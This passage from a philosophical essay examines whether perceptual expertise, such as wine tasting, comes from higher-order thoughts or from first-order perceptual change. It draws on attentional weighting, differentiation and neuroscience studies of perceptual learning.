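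Byrne denies that "red" has this second meaning. Rosenthal appeals to afterimages, the patches of colour people see after staring at something bright. He takes a red afterimage to be an experience, which cannot be red in the way a tomato is. Byrne replies that people talking about their afterimages mean the patch that seems to float on the wall. They can also say that an afterimage is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato. If "red" meant something different in each case, the comparison should sound as odd as "You and a low-carb diet are both healthy", but it doesn't.

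He then keeps three of Rosenthal's ideas. First, a perception is conscious because the person is aware of something. Second, that something is a quality, which is why seeing red differs from seeing green. Third, the quality can exist when nobody is conscious of it. If there are no mental qualities, the obvious candidate for this quality is the colour of the object seen, since a tomato stays red in a closed refrigerator. Conscious seeing is then awareness of colours and other qualities in the world, as Dretske said.

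The argument about language works best against qualities that everyone notices constantly. Rosenthal also defines a mental quality by its role in discrimination, and something in the drinker's taste states must let him tell two wines apart even if he has no word for it. Byrne could accept this and still say that the drinker is aware only of the wine. But then they disagree about what we are aware of when we taste something, and the meaning of "red" will not settle that.

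One of Rosenthal's two objections to Dretske's theory is that if a state is conscious because it makes us aware of something, then all perceiving is conscious. This seems to conflict with experiments on masked stimuli and with blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and can guess correctly about things they deny seeing. Byrne accepts that the theory has this consequence but does not think the experiments refute it. He draws on the philosopher Ian Phillips, who argues that blindsight may be very poor conscious vision combined with caution about reporting it. A masked stimulus might affect later processing without being perceived at all, or people might perceive it consciously and then forget or misjudge their experience.

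Rosenthal also argues that if there is something it is like *for* a person to taste wine, it must seem to her that she is tasting it. Byrne replies, using an example from the philosophy of language, that we can ask what it will be like for the United Kingdom to leave the European Union without suggesting that the United Kingdom is aware of anything. The word "for" only indicates who or what the event affects. This seems right about the word, but the higher-order theory could still be true for some other reason.

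First-order theorists can disagree about discrimination without awareness, as with the drinker who can pick out the lower half of the bottle but swears that both halves taste the same. Byrne's version of the theory implies, awkwardly, that if he perceives a difference between the tastes, he experiences it and is wrong about his own experience. On Tye's condition, he may not experience the difference, since it might affect his guesses without being available to shape his beliefs.

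### Pine trees

Philosophers usually argue about learned experience using examples in which the difference that learning makes seems obvious. Susanna Siegel imagines a woman who has to cut down all the pines in a grove and leave the other trees standing. After several months, the pines begin to look different to her. Siegel argues that the best explanation is that the woman's visual experience now represents some of the trees as pines, which it could not do before.

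Other philosophers think perceptual learning can explain the change more simply. Connolly regards it as attentional weighting. The woodcutter now attends to whatever marks out a pine, perhaps the needles or the shape of the crown, and this makes the tree look different even though she could see those features before. Valtteri Arstila combines two other mechanisms: differentiation, by which she comes to see differences between trees that she used to miss, and unitization, by which she comes to see a group of features as a single pattern. On both accounts, her experience need not represent the property of being a pine.

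These are all first-order explanations, since they concern how the trees appear, not the woodcutter's thoughts about herself. But a HOT theorist could explain the example too. Perhaps her visual states haven't changed since the first day, but she used to think of herself as seeing a tall green tree and now thinks of herself as seeing something with that particular bristly look.

A forced-choice test, given on the first day and repeated over the following months, would help distinguish these explanations. The woodcutter would see a pine branch and say which of two other branches comes from the same kind of tree. If her score is high from the start and does not improve, Arstila's appeal to differentiation looks doubtful and the higher-order explanation becomes more attractive. Siegel's explanation would also remain possible, because a person might begin to see trees as pines without getting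 any better at comparing their shapes. A large improvement would favour a change in perception, though it could come from attention, differentiation, or both. The fact that pines look different after a few months does not favour any of these explanations.

The woodcutter presumably also learned some facts about pines, and philosophers disagree about whether such beliefs alter perception directly, an effect called cognitive penetration. Burnston (2021), in *Perceptual Learning, Categorical Perception, and Cognitive Permeation*, argues that beliefs only help to start the learning that changes perception. A foreman might tell the woodcutter to look for needles. Such advice is useful only if it mentions something she can already see, so it cannot describe the new look that she has yet to learn. She has to learn that by looking at the trees, as her perception comes to accentuate the differences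 between pines and other trees and to make pines look more alike. Burnston is not writing about higher-order thoughts, but his argument suggests how a course in wine vocabulary might work. The new words could direct the pupils' attention to parts of the taste, and repeated tasting could then change how they perceive it.

### Hearing a new language

The second disputed example is speech. The philosopher Ned Block says that French sounds different once you have learned it, and several others, including Tye and Siegel, make similar claims about foreign languages. One intuitive explanation is that the learner now hears what the words mean.

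The philosopher Casey O'Callaghan denies that language learners come to hear meanings. He argues that they come to hear phonological features, the sound differences that a particular language uses to distinguish its words, and that these features are enough to explain why the language sounds different. Berit Brogaard thinks learners do hear meanings. An opponent might say that they hear only sounds and then work out the meaning from the context. Brogaard answers that practice changes how we perceive speech, so that we take in larger chunks and fewer separate parts, and that background information directly affects how the language sounds.

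A singer who has learned to pronounce Italian perfectly without understanding it would help to separate the two views. If O'Callaghan is right, Italian should sound to her much as it does to someone who understands it, apart from differences in emotion, imagery and the like. If Brogaard is right, she should still fail to hear something that a person who understands Italian hears. Hearing the speech chunked into words would not by itself favor either view, since the singer may also have learned where the words begin and end.

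O'Callaghan and Brogaard agree that the learner's perception of speech changes. A HOT theorist could again say that the sounds produced the same auditory states from the start, and that the learner has only become aware of those states in finer detail. Speech is easier to test than pine trees, because researchers can play two sounds that differ in a single feature and measure d′ before and after training. O'Callaghan would have trouble explaining an unchanged d′ if the language had come to sound quite different. A rise in d′ would make it hard to maintain that the auditory states had stayed the same.

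### The mixed view

Rosenthal already accepts that mental qualities change along with the ability to discriminate, but he has to deny that new auditory qualities are enough to change what the learner consciously hears.

This leaves room for a mixed view, on which practice changes the qualities and higher-order thoughts determine whether and how the person is aware of the change. Suppose a drinker's JND for sugar falls from 2 grams per litre to 1. Wines with 10 and 11 grams, which used to produce the same taste quality in him, now produce different ones. If he thinks of each taste only as fairly sweet, the wines will still taste the same to him, but they will taste different once he thinks of one taste as sweeter than the other.

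The drinker needed a new thought for this but no new concept, because he has known what "sweeter" means since childhood. So if experimenters showed that practice changes experience without teaching anyone a new concept, they would refute the idea that experts always need new concepts, but not HOT theory. To refute HOT theory, they would have to show that experience can change without a new higher-order thought, and nobody knows how to check directly that an unconscious thought is absent.

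Once a HOT theorist adopts the mixed view and accepts that practice changes the qualities, wine tasters no longer provide special support for higher-order thoughts. If the tasters' sensitivity and experience improve together, the first-order account explains the improvement with one change, while the mixed view needs two.

The two views predict different effects of training, but changes in confidence must be interpreted carefully because better discrimination normally improves metacognitive sensitivity by itself. Suppose a taster must say which half of the bottle each glass came from, and feels confident whenever the internal signal is at least one standard deviation from the midpoint between the two average responses. With a d′ of 1, she would feel confident about 45 per cent of her right answers and 22 per cent of her wrong ones, compared with 59 and 14 per cent with a d′ of 2. Her confidence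 would separate right answers from wrong ones much better, even though she still judged her signals by the same standard. A gain in metacognitive sensitivity therefore suggests a higher-order change only if it exceeds what the rise in d′ would produce.

The table sets out what each view predicts for a trained taster.

| View | Forced-choice d′ | Fineness of report | Appearance | Metacognitive sensitivity |
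|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Higher-order change only** | No change | Finer | Changes, though the taste states stay the same | May rise without d′, but no firm prediction |
| **First-order change suffices** | Rises if the test uses the differences learned | No firm prediction, since the taster may lack words | Changes with the perceptual states, and needs no new higher-order thought | Should rise with d′; no firm prediction of any further gain |
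| **Mixed** | Rises if the test uses the differences learned | Finer if awareness improves too | Changes only if higher-order thoughts change too | No firm prediction; may lag behind d′ |
| **Response change only** | No change if only the readiness to answer shifts; may rise with better memory or strategy | May become finer through new labels | No change, whatever the taster says | No firm prediction; feedback may improve it |

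The appearance column is the hardest to fill in from an experiment because, on any of the four views, a taster might say that the wine now tastes different. Experimenters can ask tasters to match wines or judge their similarity rather than describe them, but those answers may also depend on memory and on what the taster thinks the experimenter wants.

Suppose nevertheless that training raised d′ but the wines went on tasting the same on every available measure. The mixed view explains this easily, because the taster's perception could have changed without her yet being aware of it. Tye could say that the new information is not yet available to her beliefs. Byrne would have to say either that she does not perceive the difference that guides her answers, or that she experiences it and fails to realise that she does. If instead the wines tasted different while d′ stayed the same, that would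 favour a higher-order change, but only if the experimenters had tested the right differences. A taster who had learned to attend to tannin might do no better at distinguishing levels of sugar, so a test that used only sugar would miss the change in her perception.

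## Attentional weighting: learning which features matter

A novice may register the differences an expert uses but give them little influence on what he notices or says. Attentional weighting is learning to give some features or dimensions more influence and others less. In Goldstone's 1998 review, "red" and "3 centimeters" are features, while colour and length are dimensions, each an ordered series of features. A taster might learn to give more weight to a dimension, such as acidity, or to a feature, such as a particular smell.

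Learned attentional weighting lasts longer than a momentary shift of attention and requires no decision. If a host says "notice the acidity", a guest can do so and then forget about it when the conversation moves on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Wayne Wu, describes learned weighting as attention that has become automatic with respect to a particular property. A taster with this kind of attention may still choose when to drink and how long to hold the wine in his mouth, but he attends to the acidity whether or not he intends to.

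Automatic attention is hard to distinguish from a good habit that the expert could drop at will. The best evidence that it is automatic comes from people whose attention keeps going to the same place even when this makes them perform worse.

### Fencers and letters

A fencing attack takes less than 300 milliseconds, and even world-class fencers have ordinary reaction times, so they have to predict where the weapon will land. In *Visual perception in fencing*, Hagemann, Schorer and colleagues (2010) showed film clips of attacks to 15 of Germany's top 60 fencers, 15 regional competitors and 32 sports students who had never fenced. Each clip stopped between 40 and 120 milliseconds before the weapon landed, and viewers chose among five possible targets, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The top fencers were right 52.6 per cent of the time, the regional fencers 47.0 per cent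 and the students 40.1 per cent.

The researchers analysed the eye movements of 21 of these people frame by frame. All three groups looked mostly at the opponent's lower trunk and weapon, but the top fencers spent 15 per cent of their viewing time on the upper trunk. The students spent 4 per cent there and looked more at the upper legs than the top fencers did. The regional fencers had fenced for about as many years as the top group but trained less than half as often, and they spent only 5 per cent of their time on the upper trunk. *Do expert fencers engage the same visual perception strategies as beginners?* tracked eye movements during duels. The experts paid less attention to the foil than beginners did and relied mainly on the upper torso and armed hand.

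Hagemann and colleagues also hid parts of the opponent's body because, as they stress, people can look at one place and take in information from another. The top fencers scored 50.0 per cent when the trunk and attacking arm were hidden, but 57.2 per cent when the head was hidden. The students scored about 41 per cent whichever part was hidden. The fencers were evidently using something in the trunk region that the students were not, though that region included the weapon, so the information need not have come from the trunk itself.

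Highlighting the trunk with a transparent red patch hardly helped the students. But the patch didn't change where people looked, so it may not have redirected their attention. In an earlier badminton study led by Hagemann, novices who trained with such patches improved more than a group who trained without them, which suggests that guiding attention can help people learn.

The encyclopedia treats the fencers as a standard example of attentional weighting, and they probably are one. But nobody asked them to ignore the upper trunk, so they may have attended to it only because that was a good strategy.

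Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, tested whether people can switch trained attention off. At the start of each trial, four participants each memorised four consonants. They then watched 20 displays of two letters, each shown for 200 milliseconds, and responded if they saw one of the four. For two participants, the targets always came from the letters B to L and the distractors from Q to Z, and for the other two it was the reverse. Over 1,500 trials, detection rose from just over half of the targets to about 90 per cent, while false alarms fell from about 12 to 3 per cent.

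After 2,100 trials the experimenters swapped the two sets of letters and told the participants about the change. The hit rate fell well below its level at the start of training. The participants had first reached a hit rate of 90 per cent after about 900 trials, but after the swap they took about 2,100 to reach it again.

Another experiment suggests why. People who had already had similar training searched for targets on one diagonal of a square display and ignored the other. They normally found 84 per cent of the targets, but only 62 per cent when a character from their old target set appeared on the ignored diagonal at the same time. The old target seems to have drawn their attention to the wrong diagonal. They were not just responding to it out of habit, because they made no more false alarms than usual when it appeared without a real target. Characters that had been targets on some training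 trials and distractors on others had at most a small effect.

The participants also reported that trained letters seemed to "jump out" from the page when they were reading outside the laboratory. One of them waited an hour or more after a session before trying to read. Shiffrin and Schneider grant that people may have some control over such attention, but these participants could not switch it off by deciding to. They could already recognise every letter before training began, so they did not have to learn any new letter concepts, though they may have come to think of the targets as a group.

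### Weighted distance

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky proposed a mathematical model of how attention affects categorisation. Each stimulus has a position in a psychological space, and attention stretches the space along some dimensions and shrinks it along others. In a simple version of the model,

distance = sum over dimensions of (weight × difference)

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The weights add up to 1. The overall sensitivity, c, determines how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Identical stimuli have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity close to 0.

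Suppose that c is 10 and two wines match in sweetness but differ by 0.2 in acidity. A novice gives sweetness a weight of 0.9 and acidity a weight of 0.1. The distance between the wines is then 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and their similarity is exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. After training, his weights are 0.3 for sweetness and 0.7 for acidity. The distance is now 0.14 and the similarity about 0.25, so the wines seem much less alike to him.

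Because the weights add up to 1, the taster's greater attention to acidity leaves less for sweetness. If two other wines match in acidity but differ by 0.2 in sweetness, their similarity rises from about 0.17 to 0.55. An increase in c would instead have made both pairs less similar. Nosofsky and Johansen also treat attention to dimensions and overall sensitivity as separate influences on similarity. To find out which had changed, an experimenter would have to test the taster on both sweetness and acidity.

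### Sorting squares

Goldstone (1994), in *Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination*, ran four experiments on whether learning to sort things changes how well people can tell them apart. In one version, participants learned to sort squares into two groups by size or by brightness. They then judged whether the two squares in each pair were physically identical. Goldstone compared their d′ with that of people who had done no sorting, rather than with their own d′ before training.

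People who had learned to sort by size were more sensitive to differences in size than the untrained group, especially at the boundary between the two categories. Goldstone also tested whether people lost sensitivity to differences that had not mattered for the sorting. He found this loss in only one case, with dimensions that people can easily attend to separately. People also did not become worse at telling apart members of the same category that differed on the dimension used for sorting.

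A rise in overall sensitivity together with a shift in weight would explain these results better than a simple transfer of weight from one dimension to the other. If people had a fixed amount of weight to share out, those who sorted by size should regularly have become worse at judging brightness.

Extra weight on size should stretch the whole size dimension equally, so the advantage at the boundary needs a further explanation. The stretching may be local, but Nosofsky (1988) points out that moving one stimulus away from its neighbours also changes the distances between those neighbours and the other stimuli. He also discusses an alternative in which each stimulus corresponds to a distribution rather than a single point. Attention might then make responses to a stimulus less variable, which would raise d′ without moving the averages apart.

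Participants might also have silently named the category of each square and answered "different" whenever the names differed. This would be a response change that helped most at the category boundary. It would not help with two squares from the same category, so it cannot easily explain a gain along the rest of the dimension. In *Using a Task-Filled Delay During Discrimination Trials*, de Leeuw and Andrews call the evidence about the level at which such effects occur "complex".

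In the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing Is Seeing*, Goldstone describes this training as "learning new concepts", so the experiment does not show what practice can do without new concepts. But the participants were taught concepts of two groups of squares, not of their own visual states, and they already knew what "larger" and "brighter" meant.

### Weighting without awareness

If weighting affected only what people consciously see, a HOT theorist could argue that it is itself a change in awareness. In *Feature-Based Attentional Weighting and Re-weighting in the Absence of Visual Awareness*, Güldener, Jüllig and colleagues (2021) tested whether weighting also affects unseen stimuli. They showed people a patch of stripes for 33 milliseconds, then covered it with a mask of random dots. Participants said whether the stripes were vertical or tilted, then rated how well they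 had seen them. In each block of trials, three-quarters of the tilted patches leaned the same way, which the researchers expected to give that tilt extra weight.

When participants reported seeing nothing, they did no better than chance at telling vertical stripes from tilted ones. But their correct answers on these trials were about 110 milliseconds slower when the stripes had just changed from the common tilt to another orientation than when the orientation stayed the same. The researchers conclude that the unseen change shifted attentional weights.

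This evidence is rather fragile. The analysis of response times included only 13 of the 21 participants. The delay was significant only on unseen trials, but in the main analysis it was not significantly larger on those trials than on the others. It was significantly larger in a follow-up analysis that included only changes after an unseen patch. The researchers also timed only correct answers, and people who perform at chance get many of those by luck.

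Güldener and colleagues acknowledge that the participants had probably learned which tilt was common from the patches they did see. The common tilt also varied between blocks, so the experiment concerns a short-lived bias, not the lasting weights of an expert. Still, if the result is right, weights can shift in response to something a person does not consciously see, so a shift in weight need not be a change in awareness. Rosenthal could accept this, since he thinks mental qualities can be unconscious.

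### Does the quality space stretch?

The same formula describes two ways the similarity of the two wines could fall from 0.82 to 0.25. The drinker's taste states may differ more than they used to, which would mean his quality space has stretched. Or they may differ exactly as before, while he relies more on the part that carries information about acidity, as in models that reweight sensory signals at the decision stage.

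Experimenters could test this by telling people what to attend to. Suppose a novice notices a difference in acidity only when it reaches 0.3, but detects a difference of 0.1 once someone tells her that only acidity varies. If a trained taster detects 0.1 with or without the hint, training has probably changed only what he attends to by default. If he detects 0.05, he can make distinctions she cannot make even when she knows what to look for, which makes it more plausible that his quality space has stretched.

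This example also raises a difficulty for Rosenthal, who builds the quality space from JNDs. The novice's JND depends on what she attends to. If her quality space depends on what she can discriminate at that moment, her mental qualities change whenever her attention shifts. If it depends on the finest discriminations she can make under good conditions, weighting can change which distinctions she uses without changing the space. The second option seems better, because a distracted person does not lose the ability to discriminate.

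But the second option lets the HOT theorist reply that the novice may always have had different taste qualities for the two levels of acidity, and that attention makes her aware of the difference. Connolly's appeal to attention in the pine-tree case fits this reply rather well.

Goldstone's experiment with squares does not rule out this reply either. People who say "same" or "different" report what they think they see, and like the viewers in Raffman's experiment, they may register a difference without noticing it. If training made them aware of the difference, their d′ on a same/different test would rise without any change in their visual states. To rule this out, experimenters would also have to use a matching or forced-choice task.

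First-order theorists can answer that the drinker is attending to the wine's acidity and does not need a thought about his own mind to do that. On Tye's theory, extra weight could put information about acidity in a position to affect the drinker's beliefs and desires, and the wine would then taste sharper to him even if his early taste processing had not changed. The letter searches make this answer more attractive, because trained letters drew people's attention even when they tried to attend elsewhere. A HOT theorist could agree and still hold that a letter "jumps out" in experience only if the reader also has a thought about seeing it, and the search results cannot settle whether this is so.

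Attentional weighting makes it harder to infer from someone's expertise that they have learned new concepts. Rosenthal may be right that the wine taster becomes aware of sensory qualities he already had, but practice could have caused this by redirecting his attention, without his learning any new words or concepts for those qualities.

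## Differentiation: telling apart what seemed the same

Differentiation is learning to tell apart stimuli or dimensions that one could not tell apart before, whereas attentional weighting gives more influence to differences a person could already make out. The standard example of differentiation is James's man with the Madeira. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an older one from the fourteenth-century Hindu philosopher Vedānta Deśika. He wrote that the similarity of a precious stone's colours at first hides the differences among them, but that jewellers eventually see these differences.

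The drinker and the jeweller learn to tell stimuli apart. People can also learn to tell dimensions apart, by judging separately two qualities they used to confuse. A novice might call a wine "strong" whether it has more alcohol or more tannin. If he later rates the alcohol correctly regardless of the tannin, he has separated the two dimensions. He could do this without getting any better at saying whether two wines differ.

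### Learning English sounds and Japanese characters

Japanese does not use the English sounds /r/ and /l/ to distinguish words, and many Japanese speakers have trouble telling them apart. In 1991 Logan, Lively and Pisoni trained six native Japanese speakers who had lived in the United States for six months to three years, and the training made them better at distinguishing the two sounds. The encyclopedia treats this as a case of differentiation, though the listeners could already tell the sounds apart, if poorly. The result fits O'Callaghan's idea that language learners come to hear new phonological features, but it also fits the idea that they always heard the relevant difference and learned to rely on it.

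The 2025 Kanji experiment, *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing*, followed a similar improvement in more detail. On each training trial, 27 Spanish speakers with no experience of Kanji saw two characters in turn, each for a tenth of a second, and said whether they were the same, without feedback on their answers. The second character was always rotated 90 degrees so that participants could not just match the images. Their mean d′ roughly doubled over six training sessions, with test sessions in between.

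In the test sessions, the first character stayed on the screen for between 17 milliseconds and one second. Participants needed about 140 milliseconds to reach a d′ of 1.68 before training and about 45 after four training sessions. When they had a full second to look, their d′ rose only from 2.81 to 3.49 over the entire experiment. Sixteen of them also took a test with new characters and did about as well as with the familiar ones at seven of the eight durations, so they had learned more than what 30 particular characters looked like.

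The experiment probably overstates how much a typical person would gain. The researchers dropped anyone whose d′ had not risen by at least 0.4 by the fifth training session, because they assumed these people were not really doing the task. They also urged participants who had stopped improving to pay more attention. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to comparing rotated shapes, since no comparison group practised the same task with other pictures. The researchers accept that part of the improvement could be procedural, and the test with new characters does not rule this out because it used the same procedure.

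### One rise in d′, several possible causes

Even a perfectly controlled rise in d′ would leave open what had changed. A person can raise d′ by widening the gap between the average internal responses or by reducing their spread, or noise. In a two-alternative forced choice, where someone meets both stimuli and says which is which,

proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The √2 is there because the person compares two noisy responses, not one.

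| | Gap | Noise | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Training halves the noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Training doubles the gap | 2 | 2 | 1 | 76% |

An experimenter who sees only the answers cannot tell the last two rows apart. Halving the noise also doesn't require any change in the senses. Suppose the brain bases its decision on the sum of two independent signals. One comes from detectors that respond to the difference between the stimuli, and it has a gap of 1 and a noise of 1. The other comes from detectors that do not respond to the difference, and it has a noise of about 1.73. The squares of independent noises add, so the total noise is √(1 + 3) = 2, and d′ is 0.5. If the person learns to disregard the useless signal, d′ rises to 1, although both sets of detectors respond as they did before.

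### Early change or better readout

Many researchers nevertheless thought they could locate the change by looking at how far an improvement spreads. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Advances in perceptual learning*. Neurons at the first stages of visual processing in the cortex respond to a small part of the visual field and a narrow range of orientations. If practice helps only with the trained orientation, or only at the trained place, it has probably changed neurons of this kind. On these grounds, Karni and Sagi (1991), in *Where practice makes perfect in texture discrimination*, proposed that learning to discriminate textures had altered cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to changes in orientation. Researchers who favour this view also point to learning confined to one eye, because the primary visual cortex is the only part of the cortex that keeps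 the two eyes' signals separate.

Barbara Dosher and Zhong-Lin Lu proposed in 1998 that the brain may instead learn to make better use of sensory signals that stay the same. On this view, practice changes the readout, the connections through which sensory signals reach a decision. Petrov, Dosher and Lu (2005), in *The Dynamics of Perceptual Learning*, explain that specific learning is no evidence against this view, because both accounts predict it. Each connection in the readout starts at a detector that covers one place and prefers one orientation. If practice strengthens the connections from detectors for vertical lines in the upper left, people will improve only with vertical lines in the upper left.

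A more informative experiment keeps the stimuli similar and changes the task. If practice sharpens the sensory signals, every task that depends on those signals should benefit. Petrov and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which people practised a vernier task, judging whether two lines are out of alignment. Their performance on that task improved by 65 per cent, but their ability to judge orientation improved by less than 10 per cent. Both tasks probably rely on the same orientation-sensitive neurons, though someone who thinks practice changes early sensory processing can reply that they use different ones.

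Recordings from monkeys have not settled the question either. In *Practising orientation identification improves orientation coding in V1 neurons* (2001), Schoups, Vogels and colleagues found that after training, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) that preferred orientations about 20 degrees from the trained one became more sensitive to small changes in tilt. But Petrov and colleagues point out that this change was too small to explain how much the monkeys improved. Ghose, Yang and Maunsell (2002) did not find the change. Only one of their 64 statistical comparisons was significant, and it concerned neurons that training should not have affected.

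### How a readout can learn

Petrov and colleagues built a computer model to show that reweighting alone could produce perceptual learning. The model receives the same images as human participants and classifies a patch of stripes as tilted left or right.

1. A bank of detectors responds to the image. Each detector prefers one orientation and one width of stripe.
2. The model scales the responses by the overall level of activity and adds random noise.
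3. A decision unit multiplies each detector's response by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. A positive total means "right" and a negative one means "left".
4. After the trial, each weight shifts slightly according to how well the detector's response went with the correct answer.
5. The next image reaches the same unchanged detectors, but the decision unit now combines their responses with the new weights.

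The learning rule is Hebbian, after Donald Hebb's idea that a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. A simplified version is

change in weight = learning rate × detector's response × correct answer

with the response measured from the detector's average, and the correct answer counted as +1 for "right" and −1 for "left".

Suppose detector A responds +1 when the stripes tilt right and −1 when they tilt left, while detector B responds to the background and is equally likely to give +1 or −1 with either tilt. Both weights start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. The stripes tilt right on two trials, and B gives +1 on the first and −1 on the second. A's weight rises to 0.7, while B's rises to 0.6 and returns to 0.5. The stripes then tilt left on two trials. A's response and the correct answer are both −1, so their product is positive and A's weight rises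 to 0.9. B's weight drops to 0.4 and returns to 0.5. For the useful and useless signals in the earlier example, weights of 0.9 and 0.5 would raise d′ from 0.5 to about 0.72. A working model also has to stop the weights from growing indefinitely.

Petrov and colleagues compared their full model with 13 people who each made 9,600 judgments over eight days. The stripes tilted ten degrees left or right and appeared against a noisy texture that leaned mostly left or mostly right. The texture's lean switched about every two days. People improved overall, but their d′ dropped after each switch and then recovered. The drops equalled about 40 per cent of the total improvement and had not shrunk by the fifth switch.

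The model shows the same drops. When the texture leans left, detectors for leftward tilt are active whatever the stripes do, so their activity is a poorer guide to the answer, and the best weights differ between the two textures. If people had learned a separate set of connections for each texture, the drops should have faded after the first few switches. Sharper detectors for the stripes would not obviously produce the drops either, because the stripes were the same throughout. The experiment is good evidence that reweighting was at work in this task. The model's success shows that reweighting is enough to explain the results, but not that the participants' detectors stayed the same, because the modellers had fixed the detectors in advance.

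### Double training

In 2008, Xiao and colleagues further weakened the argument from specificity to early change with a method called double training. People practised judging contrast at one place in the visual field and did an unrelated task, judging orientation, at another. Their improvement in judging contrast then carried over to the second place, where they had never practised it. Researchers later found the same for orientation. According to *Within-quadrant position and orientation specificity after extensive orientation discrimination learning*, learning at one position largely generalises to another if people have already met the stimulus there during an irrelevant task.

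If the learning changed only the neurons that cover the first location, practicing an unrelated task at a second location should not spread it there. But double training is also hard to explain with the simplest readout account, in which every connection starts from a detector for one location. A readout theorist has to add a stage that covers both locations and explain why the learning helps at the second location only after some practice there.

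Stimulating the second place is not always enough for learning to transfer there. *Bottom-up and top-down influences at untrained conditions determine perceptual learning specificity* reports that when people practised a vernier task while a patch of stripes flashed elsewhere, their learning did not transfer. It proposes that they concentrated on the training location and so suppressed the other stimulus. Experimenters can avoid this suppression by alternating the two tasks, as in double training, or by presenting the second stimulus so that people are not aware of it. If that is right, learning can spread to a place where the person is not aware of anything, which would be hard to explain as an effect of finer awareness.

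Some learning remains specific to the trained locations even after varied training. Le Dantec and Seitz (2012), in *High Resolution, High Capacity, Spatial Specificity in Perceptual Learning*, trained people to find targets at 24 locations. Participants still did significantly better at those locations than at 12 others where the target had not appeared during training. The length of practice may matter too, since several studies have found that learning becomes more specific as training goes on.

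Perceptual learning can transfer from one sense to another. In *A supramodal and conceptual representation of subsecond time revealed with perceptual learning*, eight people alternated between blocks of practice at judging short intervals between sounds and blocks of practice at judging visual contrast. Their judgments of visual intervals improved about as much as those of people who had practised on visual intervals directly. Practice on sounds alone produced only about 60 per cent as much visual improvement. Eight people are too few to show that the two kinds of training are equally good, but a transfer of this size can't come from changes confined to the early stages of hearing. The paper calls what people learned "conceptual" because it does not belong to one sense. But a representation of a tenth of a second is still about the world, so the result is no evidence that people acquired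 concepts of their own sensations.

Readout accounts do best when they predict where learning will spread. *Selective transfer of perceptual learning in parafoveal second-order motion*, from 2026, tested such a prediction with moving patterns. ("Second-order" here refers to patterns that stand out by their contrast or texture rather than their brightness, not to thoughts about thoughts.) If practice strengthens connections at the stage that extracts motion, it should also help with ordinary moving patterns, which pass through that stage, but not with stationary versions of the practised patterns, which bypass it. The experiment confirmed both predictions. This supports the principle that learning spreads to tasks with shared connections, though a change in the motion detectors themselves might spread in the same way.

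### When the brain's response changes

Researchers can also look for the change in the timing of brain activity, because the first signals to reach the visual cortex arrive before those that depend on attention and decision. In *Neural Mechanisms of Human Perceptual Learning*, Hamamé, Cosmelli and colleagues (2011) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten people who spent five days searching for a triangle in one orientation among triangles in others. Their sensitivity (d′) rose for four days, then levelled off, and it fell when the target changed to a new orientation.

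The earliest visual responses, within about 180 milliseconds of the display, did not change detectably. A response between 200 and 350 milliseconds, which researchers associate with picking out a target, grew with practice and shrank again when the target changed. A later response, from about 320 milliseconds, also grew but stayed as large with the new target. People seem to have learned something about the particular triangle and something more general about the task. The lack of a detectable early change is weaker evidence, because the target could appear in any of 24 positions and, as Hamamé and colleagues note, small changes at different positions may have cancelled out in the averages.

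Hamamé and colleagues also argue that learning has two stages. Gamma-band activity, a fast brain rhythm, rose until the third day and then declined. They suggest the brain first strengthens connections among many neurons and then keeps only the most selective ones. This two-stage account is speculative, since gamma activity did not correlate with performance and did not change when the target changed.

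Recordings from inside the brain give a clearer result. In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two macaques to find a row of aligned bars hidden among randomly oriented ones, while recording from V4, an area in the middle of the visual hierarchy. The monkeys improved over 15 days, but when the row was rotated 90 degrees, their performance fell almost to its starting level.

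V4's response in the first 95 milliseconds after the pattern appeared did not change during training. Between 95 and 500 milliseconds, its activity distinguished the hidden row from noise increasingly well, and this improvement also largely vanished when the row was rotated. Surprisingly, in the monkey with enough orientation-selective sites to compare, neurons that preferred orientations far from the row's gained nearly as much sensitivity (55 per cent) as those that preferred similar orientations (60 per cent), a difference well within chance.

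If training had fine-tuned V4's filters, the gain should have appeared from the first response onwards, mainly in neurons tuned to the trained orientation. If training had changed only a later readout, V4 should not have changed. Guo and colleagues propose that higher areas learn to recognise the row and then send a broad signal back to V4. Only the trained orientation triggers this signal, so the improvement is specific to that orientation even though the signal reaches neurons of every kind.

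The evidence for feedback is good but indirect. Late activity can also come from slow forward signals or connections within V4, and a quicker shift of attention might explain part of the gain. In the first 95 milliseconds, V4 barely distinguished the row from noise, so a small early improvement would have been easy to miss. Guo and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks in which the animal must combine information from across a scene, and accept that simple orientation judgments may depend on changes in the early filters.

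Brain stimulation experiments also suggest that perceptual learning involves more than one site. In *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer*, He and colleagues trained people to detect contours while a weak, randomly varying current passed through part of the head. They report that stimulating the visual cortex, at the back of the head, increased learning overall, whereas stimulating the parietal cortex, further forward, helped people transfer what they had learned to contours with a different curvature. Such effects vary a good deal between laboratories, so this difference needs confirming. But few recent findings fit the idea that all perceptual learning happens in one place, and He and colleagues conclude that it comes from interactions across the whole visual hierarchy.

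### If only the readout changes, has perception changed?

Suppose the readout theorists are right about some task, and training leaves every sensory signal unchanged. On one view, no first-order perceptual state has changed either. The trained person gets the same information from his senses as before but makes better decisions with it, much as a doctor might learn to give less weight to an unreliable test. The improvement would be a response change, even though it raises d′ and the person can't undo it at will.

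A HOT theorist might welcome this answer, because it means that novices already have sensory differences they could come to notice. But reweighting does not show that they do come to notice them. Petrov and colleagues' model gets better at forced choices without representing its own states, so a better readout is not evidence of a new higher-order thought.

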